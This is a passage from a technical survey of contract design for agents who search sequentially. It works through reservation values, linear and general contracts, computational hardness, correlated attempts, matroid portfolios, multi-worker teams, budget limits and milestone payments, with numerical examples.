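- **t_10 = 2:** an agent with nothing in hand becomes willing to try B.
- **t_10 − t_6 = 1.8:** the reservation values are equal, and the order changes.
- **t_10 − t_6 = 2:** an agent with a 6 in hand becomes willing to try B.
- **t_6 − t_10 = 0.2:** an agent with a 10 in hand becomes willing to try A.
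- **t_6 = t_10:** an agent with both results changes which one to hand over.

The lines divide the plane into regions, and the agent's best strategies are the same throughout each region. If a fixed strategy produces result j with probability P_j, the principal's expected gain is the sum of P_j(r_j − t_j). This is linear in the payments, so on a region with straight edges it is highest at a corner. The strategy the agent uses inside the region is still a best response at that corner, and if another strategy ties with it there, the agent chooses the one the principal prefers. Some corner is therefore at least as good for the principal as every point inside. In the example, the best contract is the point where the first three lines meet.

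Ezra and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for any fixed number of results. The lines become hyperplanes, which are flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space. To find them, the algorithm uses a formula for the reservation value under a general contract. If an action costs c and produces result j with probability p_j, its reservation value is

z = (Σ p_j t_j − c) / Σ p_j,

where both sums include only the results that pay more than z. For any given set of such results, z is linear in the payments, and there are at most 2ᵐ sets. The algorithm then needs three groups of hyperplanes, apart from those that limit how large the payments can be:

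- at most m² for which result the agent prefers to hand over,
- at most m! × nm for when the agent stops, and
- at most n² × 2²ᵐ for the order of the actions.

If m is fixed, the total grows no faster than a power of n. The same is true of the number of corners, because N hyperplanes in m dimensions have at most on the order of Nᵐ corners. The algorithm calculates the principal's gain at every corner, using the tie-breaking method described earlier, and picks the best one.

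The theorem shows that the problem is easy in principle when there are few results, but a polynomial-time search may still be impractical because the exponent grows with m. For 30 actions and five results, the search for the best share must check on the order of 4,500 candidates. The search for the best general contract can involve about 400,000 hyperplanes and on the order of 10^21 corners, even if the principal pays nothing for failure, so a principal with five kinds of result would need a better method.

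### When there are many possible results

If the number of results can grow with the project, the agent can have a huge number of best responses. Ezra and colleagues constructed a project in which every non-zero result has its own group of actions. Every action succeeds with probability 0.5. The second action in a group costs twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The payment for a result therefore determines how many actions from its group the agent is willing to try, whatever the other payments are.

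With 30 actions in three groups of ten, the principal can choose any cutoff from 1 to 10 in each group, which gives 1,000 different best responses. With many small groups, the principal can also put the groups' cheapest actions in any order by slightly changing the payments. Twelve groups allow about 479 million orders. In general, the number of best responses can grow like n to a power proportional to m, compared with at most about n²m for linear contracts.

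A large number of best responses does not prove that the best contract is hard to find. In 2024, Ezra and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm can find it when the number of results is not fixed.

Here the agent only has to sort the actions by reservation value, so any difficulty would lie in choosing the payments. Each payment affects every action that can produce the result it rewards. In the subset-sum proof for sets of actions, the hard part was instead the agent's decision.

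### Equal rewards, different evidence

A principal who finds the general contract too complicated can use the best share instead. Ezra and colleagues showed that this can reduce the principal's gain by a factor proportional to n, even with only three possible results.

In their example, a project either fails or has one of two kinds of success, each worth 1. Action i succeeds with probability 2ⁱ/2ⁿ⁺¹ and costs (2ⁱ − i)/2ⁿ⁺¹. The common kind of success has a probability equal to the action's cost, and the rare kind has the remaining probability, i/2ⁿ⁺¹. With ten actions, the numbers for three of them are as follows.

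| Action | Cost | Chance of common success | Chance of rare success | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2048 | 1/2048 | 1/2048 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 27/2048 | 27/2048 | 5/2048 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 1014/2048 | 1014/2048 | 10/2048 | 0.990 |

A linear contract must pay the agent the same share for both kinds of success. The best share is about 0.982, at which the agent is willing to try the first nine actions. The project then succeeds with probability 0.42, and the principal earns 0.0074.

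A general contract can pay 1 for a common success and almost nothing for a rare one. The payment for common successes exactly covers the cost of every action, so adding a tiny payment for rare successes makes the agent try all ten actions in turn until one succeeds. The principal keeps none of the value of common successes but nearly all the value of rare ones, and earns about 0.023. This is about three times as much as under the best share, and with 100 actions the ratio is about 26. With n actions, the principal earns at most n/2ⁿ under the best share and at least about n²/2ⁿ⁺³ under the general contract.

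The general contract does better because the two kinds of success give different evidence about what the agent did. Half of the successes from action 1 are common, compared with 99% of those from action 10. Dütting and colleagues describe the same effect in the standard model. If the agent has only two actions, the best contract pays only for the result with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the result's probability under the action the principal wants divided by its probability under the other action. A contract that pays a share of the reward must pay the same for two equally valuable results, even if they give different evidence about the agent's action.

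In this extreme case, most actions cost nearly as much as they bring in, and the principal's contract has almost no margin for error. If every cost were 1% higher than the principal believed, and a rare success paid less than 0.01, the agent would lose money on every action and do nothing. The principal would earn more from the share of 0.982 than from a general contract based on slightly wrong costs, provided the error was small enough that the agent still accepted some actions under the share. With costs 1% higher, the agent would still try the first eight actions under the share.

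The best share also earns the principal at least 1/K of the largest possible welfare if there are K critical values and doing nothing earns nothing. Suppose that at a critical value α, the agent switches from a strategy with expected reward R to one with a higher expected reward R′. The agent is indifferent at that point, so the extra cost is α(R′ − R), and welfare rises by (1 − α)(R′ − R). This is at most (1 − α)R′, which is what the principal earns at that share. The K increases add up to the largest possible welfare, so at least one of them is 1/K of it or more, and the principal earns at least that much at the corresponding share.

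For independent actions, K is at most on the order of n²m, so the best general contract earns at most on the order of n²m times as much as the best share. With three results, this bound is of order n², and the example reaches a ratio of order n, so the worst possible ratio lies between the two.

### Paying only above a threshold

General contracts also matter to a principal who knows little about the agent's options. Carroll's argument for linear contracts applies to an agent who takes a single action. In *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025) studied an agent who can try several projects, only one of which the principal knows about. They found that debt-like contracts give the principal the best worst-case guarantee. Under a debt contract, the principal takes the reward up to a fixed amount, and the agent keeps anything above it.

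Suppose the principal knows only about B, which costs 1 and yields 10 with probability 0.5. If the agent kept the whole reward, B's reservation value would be 8. With a debt of 8, the agent receives 2 when B yields 10, which is just enough to make B worth trying. The principal expects 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is all of B's expected welfare.

The principal is guaranteed at least 4 even if the agent has other independent options. If the agent finds another result worth more than 8 and stops, the principal receives 8. If the agent finds only results worth 8 or less, the agent earns nothing from them and is still willing to try B. No contract could guarantee more than 4, because B might be the agent's only option.

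A share of 0.2 also gets the agent to try B when B is the only option. But if the agent has a free shortcut that always yields 1, it can collect 0.2 and stop, which leaves the principal with 0.8. Under the debt contract, the shortcut pays the agent nothing, so the agent goes on to try B. It hands over the 1 only if B fails, and the principal earns 4.5.

The guarantee depends on the agent being able to try B after an unlisted option gives a poor result. In Carroll's model, an agent who takes an unlisted action cannot also take the known one.

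A debt contract also preserves the most productive order of search, which a share can reverse, as it did with A and B. Subtracting D from every reward lowers each positive reservation value by D, stopping at zero, so the actions whose values remain positive stay in the same order. But a principal who knows all the options can do better than debt. With A and B together, the principal earns 4.35 from the best debt contract, slightly less than from the best share and well below the 5.45 from separate payments.

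### When attempts are related

In the models so far, the agent learns nothing about one action from the result of another. In practice, two attempts often depend on the same assumption, or a failed attempt narrows down the possible solutions.

Suppose an agent can make two attempts at a project that is worth 1 if it succeeds. Each attempt costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.5. The principal's gain depends on how the two attempts are related.

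| Relation between the attempts | Chance the second works if the first fails | Best share | Chance of success | Principal's expected gain | Gain if the agent must commit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| They are independent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Exactly one of them works | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If the attempts succeed or fail together, the agent learns from a first failure that the second attempt is pointless. For example, two repairs based on the same wrong diagnosis would both fail.

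If exactly one of the two attempts works, as when a fault has two possible causes, then a failed first attempt means the second will succeed. The agent always pays for the first attempt and pays for the second attempt half the time, so the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Success is certain, so a share of 0.15 is enough.

Reservation values no longer describe the agent's best strategy. At a share of 0.15, either attempt by itself brings the agent 0.075 on average and costs 0.1, so both reservation values are negative and an agent who followed Weitzman's rule would not start. But after a failure, the second attempt is certain to bring 0.15 at a cost of 0.1, and the chance of gaining this 0.05 makes up for the expected loss of 0.025 on the first attempt. When the attempts succeed or fail together, an agent who followed the rule at a share of 0.5 would instead continue after a failure, even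 though the second attempt is certain to fail.

Between these extremes, let s be the chance that the second attempt works if the first has failed. When s is below about 0.27, the principal does best to pay for only one attempt. Above that, the principal does better by raising the share enough to get the second attempt, and once s reaches 0.5, the principal's gain is 0.35 + 0.5s. Both attempts have the same cost and the same overall chance of success whatever s is, so a principal who knows only those two numbers cannot work out the best share.

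### From related attempts to coverage

For projects that either succeed or fail, the agent can still simply fix a list of attempts in advance and work through it until one succeeds. This works because the agent stops after a success, so whenever it has a decision to make, every attempt so far has failed. Chawla and colleagues made this observation about correlated search in 2020, and Ezra and colleagues used it to connect related attempts to the coverage functions described earlier.

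The starting point is a list of scenarios, each specifying which attempts would succeed. If two independent attempts each succeed with probability 0.5, there are four scenarios, each with probability 0.25: both work, only the first works, only the second works, or neither works. If the attempts are instead correlated so that exactly one would succeed, there are two scenarios, each with probability 0.5.

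An attempt covers the scenarios in which it would succeed. A set of attempts succeeds if at least one of them covers the true scenario, so its chance of success is the total probability of the scenarios the set covers. This chance is a coverage function, with scenarios as elements and their probabilities as weights.

The conversion also works in reverse. Given any coverage function whose weights add up to at most 1, we can draw one element at random, each with probability equal to its weight, and let an attempt succeed if it covers that element. With any leftover probability, every attempt fails. This gives one scenario per element and at most one more, so a compact coverage function becomes a compact description of related attempts.

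Ezra and colleagues extended this to projects with more than two results, where the expected reward of the best result in a set is also a coverage function. But the agent can no longer fix a list of attempts in advance, because a mediocre result may have different implications for the remaining attempts than a complete failure does.

### Why the best share becomes hard to find

Ezra and colleagues used this connection to prove that with correlated attempts, approximating the best contract within any constant factor is NP-hard, even when a project can only succeed or fail. With only those two outcomes, the best contract is linear, so the result applies to both linear and general contracts.

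The proof uses a coverage puzzle that Ezra and colleagues introduced in 2023. In this puzzle, either some k actions cover everything without overlapping, or all selections overlap about as much as random ones would. The proof turns each action into an attempt that succeeds with probability 1/k and costs 1.5/(k + 1).

Suppose k is 100 and the 100 attempts cover all the scenarios without overlapping. Working through them is like looking for a key in 100 drawers. Each failure rules out one drawer, so the agent needs 50.5 attempts on average to succeed. Each attempt costs 1.5/101, so the expected cost is 0.75. At a share of 0.75, the agent breaks even and always succeeds, and the principal earns 0.25.

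If the attempts overlap, the agent is in effect searching drawers at random and often returning to ones it has already checked. Each success then takes about 100 attempts on average and costs about 1.5. The agent would lose money even if it kept the whole reward.

The proof then adds one expensive attempt that always works. Its cost depends on the approximation the supposed algorithm guarantees, and is 0.9875 for a guarantee of at least 10% of the optimum.

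| | Best gain from a share below 0.9875 | Best gain from a share of 0.9875 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Some k attempts cover everything | At least 0.25 | At most 0.0125 |
| The attempts overlap | 0 | 0.0125 |

As in the proof for sets of actions, we can tell which case holds from the share that the algorithm returns. The share must be below 0.9875 if some k attempts cover everything, and at least 0.9875 if the attempts overlap.

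Chawla and colleagues had already shown that a searcher's problem is hard to approximate when the boxes are correlated. This left the principal's problem open, because a principal might be able to find a good share without working out what the agent would do.

### What this means for ordinary projects

The coverage proof for sets of actions relied on projects with negligible profits. When attempts are related, the hard cases include projects that could earn the principal a quarter of the full value of success. No fast algorithm can find a good share for every list of scenarios unless P = NP.

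Many projects are small enough for this not to matter. With 20 possible attempts, there are about a million possible sets of failed attempts. A computer can find the agent's best plan at a given share in about 20 million operations by starting from the largest sets and working backwards. As in the set-based model, a higher share never lowers the expected reward, so the principal can search with shrinking steps. If the best contract leaves the principal at least 1% of the reward, checking about 460 shares is enough to get within 1% of the optimum.

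Some kinds of correlation are also easy to handle for any number of attempts. Suppose at most one attempt can work, as when a fault has a single unknown cause. The agent should then try attempts in increasing order of cost divided by chance of success. Each attempt may spare the agent the cost of later ones, so adding an attempt to a plan raises the expected cost by no more than adding it to only part of that plan. Expected costs are therefore submodular, while the chances of success add up. This is a case of the earlier model in which actions reinforce one another, so there are at most n critical values and the principal can find the best share in polynomial time.

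The hardness result also assumes an agent who can always find the best plan. In the puzzle, an agent who receives a share of 0.75 has to find 100 attempts that do not overlap, possibly among thousands. If the agent can do this, the principal does not need to solve the puzzle, because the principal can offer 0.75 and see whether the project succeeds. If the agent cannot, the model's prediction of the agent's response to that share is wrong, and so is the principal's calculation of what the share would earn.

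For most principals, the scenario list is likely to be the larger obstacle. Twenty attempts that can each succeed or fail allow over a million scenarios, and the attempts' costs and success rates do not determine how probable each scenario is. In the example with two attempts, a principal who wrongly assumed the attempts were independent would offer a share of 0.2. If exactly one attempt always worked, the principal would earn 0.80 instead of the 0.85 possible with the best share. If the attempts succeeded or failed together, 0.2 would still be the best share, but the principal would earn 0.40 instead of the expected 0.60.

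## Agents with their own preferences, several results, and teams

The models so far involve one agent who cares only about pay and the cost of the work, and who delivers a single result. An estate agent looking for a house on a buyer's behalf may also care which house the buyer chooses, because the agency may pay a larger bonus for selling some houses than others. Hoefer and colleagues model such preferences by letting result j of action i be worth b_ij to the principal and a_ij to the agent. The principal sees which result the agent delivers and which action produced it, but not what else the agent tried. The contract can set a separate payment t_ij for each pair of action and result.

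### Paying according to where a result came from

This payment rule helps even when the agent has no preferences of their own. In the earlier example, A, B and C cost 0.1, 1 and 0.5, and each succeeds with probability 0.5. A success yields 6 from A or C and 10 from B. A principal who must pay the same for every 6 earns at most 5.475. A principal who can tell A's 6 from C's can pay 0.2 for A's 6, 1 for C's 6 and 2 for B's 10. The agent then tries B, A and C in that order until one succeeds, and the principal earns 6.075, which is the project's entire welfare.

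Hoefer and colleagues proved that the principal can always do this when the agent has no preferences among the results. The principal works out each action's reservation value z_i as if the principal were doing the search and bearing the costs. These values are 5.8 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C. The contract then pays the agent the part of a result's worth that exceeds its action's reservation value:

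t_ij = max(0, b_ij − z_i).

This excess averages exactly c_i by the definition of a reservation value, so the agent breaks even on every action. Like the investor in the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, the agent covers all the costs in return for the excess. The principal keeps the highest capped reward, and no search can earn more. The contract is like a debt contract with a separate debt for each action, whereas the contracts of Durandard and colleagues apply one threshold to every result.

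Because the agent only breaks even, the principal relies on the agent to choose the principal's preferred order. The principal can settle the ties as before, by also giving the agent a small fraction of what the principal would otherwise keep. If the fraction is 1%, the principal still earns about 6.01.

In a revised version of *Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024), Ezra and colleagues proved that finding the best general contract is NP-hard, even for independent actions, when payments depend only on a shared list of results. Paying separately for each action's result avoids this difficulty because the principal can adjust the pay for one action without affecting the others. The principal must then know which action produced each result. A buyer can see which house the estate agent found, but a client who sees only that a program now works may not know which repair fixed it.

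### When the agent has favourites

In the standard model, a principal can subtract the agent's own enjoyment of an action from its cost. This does not work for a search, because the agent bears the cost of every action tried but benefits only from the result delivered.

Suppose an estate agent can visit a cottage and a flat. Each visit costs the agent 1, and each home turns out to be suitable with probability 0.5. A suitable cottage is worth 4 to the buyer and brings the agent a bonus of 6. A suitable flat is worth 12 to the buyer and brings the agent a bonus of 3.

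| Contract | Cottage's reservation value | Flat's reservation value | Agent's first visit | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 4 | 1 | Cottage | 5 |
| A share of 0.375 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Flat | 4.375 |
| 3 for the flat only | 4 | 4 | Flat | 5.5 |

The agent is willing to visit both homes without payment from the buyer, but starts with the wrong one. Giving the agent a share large enough to reverse the order costs the buyer more than the better order is worth. A payment for the flat alone costs less and is worthwhile.

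Hoefer and colleagues find the best share in the same way as Ezra and colleagues, except that at a share of α, a result is worth a_ij + αb_ij to the agent. Plotted against α, these values are lines that can start at different heights, so a reservation-value curve can have up to 2m + 1 straight pieces instead of m. There are still on the order of n²m shares to check, so the method runs in polynomial time. In the example, the shares to check are 0, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 1, and the best is 0.

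Hoefer and colleagues also found the best general contract when each action either fails or produces one particular result, as in the example. In this case, a payment of 1 raises an action's reservation value by exactly 1. Their algorithm first raises any negative reservation value to zero, provided the action is worth its cost to the two parties together. It then goes through the actions from the highest reservation value to the lowest. For each one, it compares leaving the value alone with raising it to match that of an action it has already placed, and keeps whichever option earns the principal the most.

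Even identical actions can require different payments. Suppose a recruiter can attend ten job fairs at a cost of 0.1 each. Each fair has a 10% chance of producing a candidate worth 3 to the employer and a 10% chance of producing a friend of the recruiter, whose placement is worth 2 to the recruiter and nothing to the employer. A recruiter who finds the candidate and expects no payment keeps looking for a friend. A payment of 1 is just enough to make the recruiter stop.

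If the employer pays for a candidate, it gains 2. If it does not pay and k fairs remain, the recruiter still delivers the candidate with probability 0.9ᵏ, for an expected gain of 3 × 0.9ᵏ. This is less than 2 only when four or more fairs remain, so the employer should pay 1 for a candidate from any of the first six fairs and nothing for one from the last four. This earns the employer about 0.93 on average, compared with 0.89 from paying at every fair and 0.72 from never paying.

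Hoefer and colleagues proved that when all actions are identical and only one result is valuable to the principal, some optimal contract has at most two phases, with a constant payment in each. A computer can therefore check all the candidates quickly. They left open whether a fast algorithm exists for agents with preferences when actions differ and have several valuable results.

### Handing over several results

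In the model of Pashkovich and colleagues, the agent may hand over several results, and the principal's reward is their total value. For example, an investment firm might hire an agent to survey opportunities and put together a portfolio, with a limit on how many investments can be of the same kind.

Suppose the portfolio may hold at most three investments, at most two of them in technology. This rule has two properties. Removing an investment from a permitted portfolio leaves a permitted portfolio. If one permitted portfolio has more investments than another, some investment that only the larger one holds can be added to the smaller one without breaking the rule. For example, if the larger portfolio holds two technology firms and an energy firm, and the smaller holds two technology firms, the energy firm can be added to the smaller. A matroid is a collection of permitted sets that has these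 two properties and includes the empty set.

A spending limit usually does not form a matroid. With a budget of 4, the agent could buy either one investment that costs 3 or two that cost 2 each, but after buying the first, it could not afford either of the others.

Actions compete less when the agent can deliver more results. If the agent can deliver the results of both A and B from the earlier example, each action is worth trying whatever the other one yields. A share of 0.2 is enough to get the agent to try both, and the principal earns 0.8 × (3 + 5) = 6.4, compared with 4.4 when the agent can deliver only one result.

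The agent's best strategy still uses reservation values. At each step, the agent scores every action whose result would still fit in the portfolio, using the reservation value for an untried action and the payment for an available result. If the highest score belongs to an available result, the agent adds it to the portfolio. If it belongs to an untried action, the agent tries the action and adds the result at once if it pays at least the reservation value. The agent stops when nothing that fits has a score of zero or more.

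There are at most about 20n²m² shares to check, but calculating what the principal earns at each one can be hard. When the agent hands over a single result, the principal only has to track the best result so far. With a matroid, however, whether the agent uses an action can depend on the whole combination of earlier results.

Suppose the actions are surveys of possible cable links between towns, and the principal wants no loops, because a loop contains a redundant cable. Loop-free sets of links form a matroid. If the agent has already surveyed the links from X to Y and from Y to Z, and each was usable with probability 0.5, then X and Z are connected with probability 0.25. A direct link from X to Z can then be added without creating a loop with probability 0.75. In a large network, many overlapping routes might already connect X and Z, which would make this probability much harder to calculate.

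Calculating it is an unreliability problem. Each element of a matroid is present with a known, independent probability, and the task is to find the probability that the elements present do not span another given element. In a network, this is the probability that the links present do not connect two given points.

Pashkovich and colleagues proved that finding the best share and solving the unreliability problem are essentially equivalent. A principal who can calculate these probabilities can work out the gain at every share on the list. Conversely, a fast algorithm for finding the best share could calculate the probabilities. The proof constructs a project with only two shares worth considering:

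- A share of zero earns the principal a known amount, β.
- A share close to 1 makes the agent willing to try an expensive action, which the agent can use only if there is room for it. The principal earns almost exactly ρ, the unknown probability that there is room.

The best share shows which of β and ρ is larger, so repeating this with different values of β narrows down ρ. The constructed project may contain duplicates of some elements, and the agent can deliver only one from each set of duplicates. The equivalence therefore holds for a matroid with such duplicates added.

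The probabilities are easy to calculate for some limits. If the agent can deliver at most k results of any kind, the principal only needs the probability that fewer than k competing results are present. A polynomial-time method also exists for laminar matroids, in which limits are nested, such as the limit on technology firms within the limit on the whole portfolio.

For networks, finding the best share is #P-hard, even if the network can be drawn flat without crossing links. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting how many selections from a list of numbers add up to a target. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Even approximating the probability that two points in a network are disconnected is as hard as a well-known counting problem for which nobody has found a fast approximation.

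A natural alternative is to simulate the agent many times at each share and average the rewards. Pashkovich and colleagues showed that this gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum, with high probability and in polynomial time, in two cases:

- **The actions have similar potential.** The largest contributions that different actions can make on average, before accounting for the limit, differ by at most a polynomial factor.
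- **There are few possible values.** Each action either fails or yields one particular value, and the number of different values across all actions is fixed.

A simulation can be very inaccurate only if an action is extremely valuable but rarely has room in the agent's selection. This can't happen in the first case, and in the second it can happen only at shares that earn the principal far less than the best share. But if an action can have two non-zero values, approximation is as hard as the general unreliability problem, even with only five different values in total. The hard cases involve actions whose probabilities and rewards span an enormous range, so simulation should still work for many ordinary portfolios.

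With a general contract, the principal may not even be able to write down a payment for each possible total value, because the number of these values can be exponential in the number of actions.

### When several workers share one project

A principal can also hire several workers for a project that succeeds or fails as a whole. Each worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and the principal sees only the outcome. In *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026) let S be the set of workers who work, f(S) the probability that the project succeeds, and α_i the share that worker i receives if it does.

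If the others in S work, worker i expects α_i f(S) − c_i from working and α_i f(S without i) from shirking. The smallest share that makes working worthwhile is therefore

α_i = c_i / (f(S) − f(S without i)),

which is the worker's cost divided by the worker's marginal contribution. The principal keeps what remains after paying every share.

Suppose a project yields a reward of 1 if it succeeds, and two workers each have a cost of effort of 0.25. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one of them works and 0.75 if both do. A principal who hires one worker offers a share of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. If the principal hires both, each adds only 0.25 to the chance of success and needs a share of 0.25/0.25 = 1. The principal would then owe twice the reward if the project succeeded, and would lose 0.75 on average.

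The shares are so large because of free-riding. A worker who shirks still gets paid whenever the other worker's effort is enough. With costs of 0.04, each worker in a pair needs a share of 0.16, for a total of 0.32, and the principal earns 0.68 × 0.75 = 0.51. A single agent who could do both jobs would have no one to free-ride on and would need a share of only 0.16, leaving the principal with 0.63.

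Teams also face a coordination problem. If two workers achieve nothing alone but succeed together with probability 0.75, and effort costs each of them 0.25, each needs a share of 1/3 to be willing to work. But a worker who expects the other to shirk will also shirk. In the model, the principal can choose any outcome in which no worker gains by changing course alone. Both workers shirking is also such an outcome, and a real team might settle on it.

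With a team, the principal must decide whom to hire, and the list of critical values for a single share no longer applies. Types of reward function that are easy for one agent are not always easy for a team.

| Reward function | One agent with many actions | Many workers with one action each |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Exact optimum in polynomial time | NP-hard to solve exactly, but has an FPTAS |
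| Gross substitutes | Exact optimum in polynomial time | At least 30% of the optimum, but not arbitrarily close to it |
| Submodular | No constant fraction using value queries | At least 16% of the optimum using value queries, or 30% with demand queries as well |
| Ultra | Exact optimum in polynomial time | No better than an exponentially small fraction |

The negative results in the first three rows assume that P ≠ NP. The 16% and 30% guarantees come from Feldman and colleagues, who improved on earlier guarantees of less than half a percent.

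Submodular rewards are easier to handle with a team than with a single agent because each worker makes only one decision. The principal can check whether a worker will exert effort by comparing two values of f, whereas a single agent's best response to a share can be NP-hard to compute. Gross substitutes rewards are harder to handle with a team because each worker's share depends on their marginal contribution, which can be a complicated function of the whole team. For example, if the reward comes from matching workers to tasks, removing one worker can set off a chain of reassignments.

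For settings where each worker can also choose among several actions, *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* gives an algorithm that uses value and demand queries to find a contract. When rewards are submodular, this contract earns a constant fraction of the optimum.

### Limits on total pay

A start-up that pays engineers in equity may have to reserve part of the company for investors. In the example with costs of 0.04, the two workers need a combined share of 0.32, so a limit of 0.3 rules out hiring both. The principal hires one worker instead and earns 0.46.

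*Budget-Feasible Contracts* (2025) shows that a budget limit only slightly weakens the approximation guarantees when each worker can only work or shirk. Its algorithm achieves a constant fraction of the best gain possible within the budget for XOS rewards, which include all submodular ones. The paper also shows that problems with different budgets are equivalent up to a constant factor, as are problems with different goals, such as maximising profit, the chance of success or welfare.

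With submodular rewards, removing workers from a team never lowers the marginal contributions of those who remain, so the shares that motivated them before are still enough. A principal who cannot afford the best team can therefore look for a good smaller team within it. *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025) considers another kind of limit, in which each worker has a size and the chosen workers' total size is capped. Each worker's share is still cost divided by marginal contribution.

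The guarantees can disappear if one worker can choose between two ways of working. In *One Action Too Many*, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues constructed a project in which one worker can take a good action or a bad one. The project succeeds with probability at least 0.5 if the worker takes the good one, and almost never otherwise. Paying for the good action alone would exceed the budget. But if one particular half of the other workers also work, the good action gains enough advantage over the bad one that paying for it fits within the budget. Finding that half can take exponentially many value and demand queries, so no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum.

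This result requires submodular rewards, a budget and a worker with more than one way of working. If any one of these is missing, algorithms can guarantee a constant fraction of the highest profit. For example, value queries are enough for this guarantee if the rewards satisfy gross substitutes. For additive rewards there is an FPTAS.

The construction also depends on a budget just short of what the principal would need to pay for the good action without the other workers. Those workers add almost nothing to the chance of success, so they can reduce the share needed for the good action only very slightly. A principal who could exceed the budget by a tiny amount could ignore them.

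A budget works differently when each worker has a separate task and the principal can see every result. In *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing*, Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2026) consider a principal who approaches workers one at a time and wants the most valuable work for a fixed budget. Total payments must stay within the budget whatever happens, not just on average. Their example is organisations that pay people to write or check data for AI systems.

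Suppose a worker's effort costs 1 and produces excellent work with probability 0.1, good work with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing useful. A worker who shirks never produces anything useful. The principal could pay 10 for excellent work only, or 2 for either excellent or good work. Both contracts cost 1 on average and are just enough to motivate the worker. But the principal must set aside 10 for the first contract until the result arrives, and only 2 for the second, so a budget of 10 would let the principal offer the second contract to five workers at once.

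A principal who approaches workers in turn can make more offers on the same budget, because money that one worker does not earn is available for the next. With a budget of 2 and two such workers, the principal can afford only one offer at a time. If the first worker produces nothing useful, the principal can make the same offer to the second, which raises the chance of a useful result from 0.5 to 0.75.

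The principal can also base the terms of later contracts on how much money is left. In one example by Feldman and colleagues, fixing each worker's contract in advance achieves at most 5/6 of the value of the best adaptive plan. Finding the best adaptive plan is NP-hard even when each worker can only work or shirk and each task has only two possible results.

If the number of effort levels or the number of possible results is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves roughly 1/16 of the optimum. It chooses the contracts and their order in advance, then skips any worker whose largest possible payment exceeds the remaining budget. If the numbers of workers, effort levels and results are all unlimited, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum unless P = NP.

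A simpler rule gives each worker the contract with the smallest maximum payment, such as the offer of 2 in the example. This rule achieves at least 1/6 of the optimum when workers choose only between working and shirking and never produce anything useful when they shirk. If workers who shirk sometimes produce something useful, the rule can perform arbitrarily badly, even when all the workers are identical.

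## Paying for progress before the project ends

So far, the principal has paid only for finished results. Many principals also see early signs of progress, such as a prototype or a test report, and could pay for those too. Whether doing so saves money depends on how much those signs reveal about the agent's hidden work.

Suppose a project has two stages and is worth 1 if it succeeds. Working in stage 1 costs the agent 0.1 and opens stage 2 with probability 0.5. If the agent idles in stage 1, stage 2 never opens. Working in stage 2 costs the agent 0.2, and the project then succeeds with probability 0.8. If the agent idles in stage 2, the project succeeds with probability 0.4.

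To get work in stage 2, the principal must pay 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for success. An agent who reaches stage 2 then expects 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Working in stage 1 gives the agent a 50% chance of this 0.2, which exactly covers the cost of 0.1. The final payment is enough to motivate work in both stages. The principal earns 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the project's entire welfare, so a milestone payment would not help.

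If stage 1 cost 0.15 instead, the principal would have to pay more. It could either pay 0.1 for opening stage 2 or raise the payment for success to 0.625, and would be left with 0.15 either way. The two methods cost the same because an agent who idles in stage 1 gets nothing under either.

A milestone payment does help when an idle agent can still succeed by luck. Suppose effort costs 0.1 and raises the chance of a good intermediate state from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent then has nothing more to do, and the project succeeds with probability 0.9 from the good state and 0.3 from the bad one.

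| The principal pays for | Chance if the agent works | Chance if the agent idles | Payment needed | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.278 | 0.563 |
| The good state | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.647 |

Effort makes the good state four times as likely but less than doubles the chance of success. Once the principal knows the state, success depends only on luck, so the principal learns nothing more about effort from it. A principal who pays for success therefore rewards luck more often than one who pays for the good state.

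### When later work also matters

Paying for the state alone can backfire if the agent has hidden work left to do. Suppose that in the good state, the project succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent does further work at a cost of 0.1, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. In the bad state, the probability is 0.3 either way.

| Payment | What the agent does | Chance of success | Principal's expected gain |
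|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.167 for the good state | Early work only | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 0.444 for success | Early and later work | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 0.117 for the good state and 0.25 for success | Early and later work | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 0.296 for success after the good state | Early and later work | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The milestone payment that worked before now leaves the principal worse off than paying nothing, because the agent collects it and stops working. The best contract pays only if the project reaches the good state and then succeeds. As in the first example, the agent's expected gain from finishing the project also motivates it to reach the good state.

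### Telling the agent how the project is going

In these examples the agent can see the state. In other projects neither side knows how good the early work is until someone evaluates it, and the result can affect how hard the agent works afterwards. *Interim Performance Evaluation in Contract Design* (Chen and Chiu, 2011) studies projects in which later work adds more to the chance of success when the early work went well.

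Suppose that after the agent's early work, the interim product is equally likely to be good or poor. Later work costs the agent 0.1. It raises a good product's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 and a poor product's from 0.1 to 0.3. Early work costs little enough that the bonuses below also motivate the agent to do it.

Without an evaluation, later work raises the chance of success by 0.3 on average. The principal offers a bonus of 0.333 for success and pays 0.2 on average. With an evaluation, the bonus can fall to 0.25 after a good result but must rise to 0.5 after a poor one, because the agent knows that further work will achieve less. The average payment falls to about 0.188, so evaluating is worthwhile.

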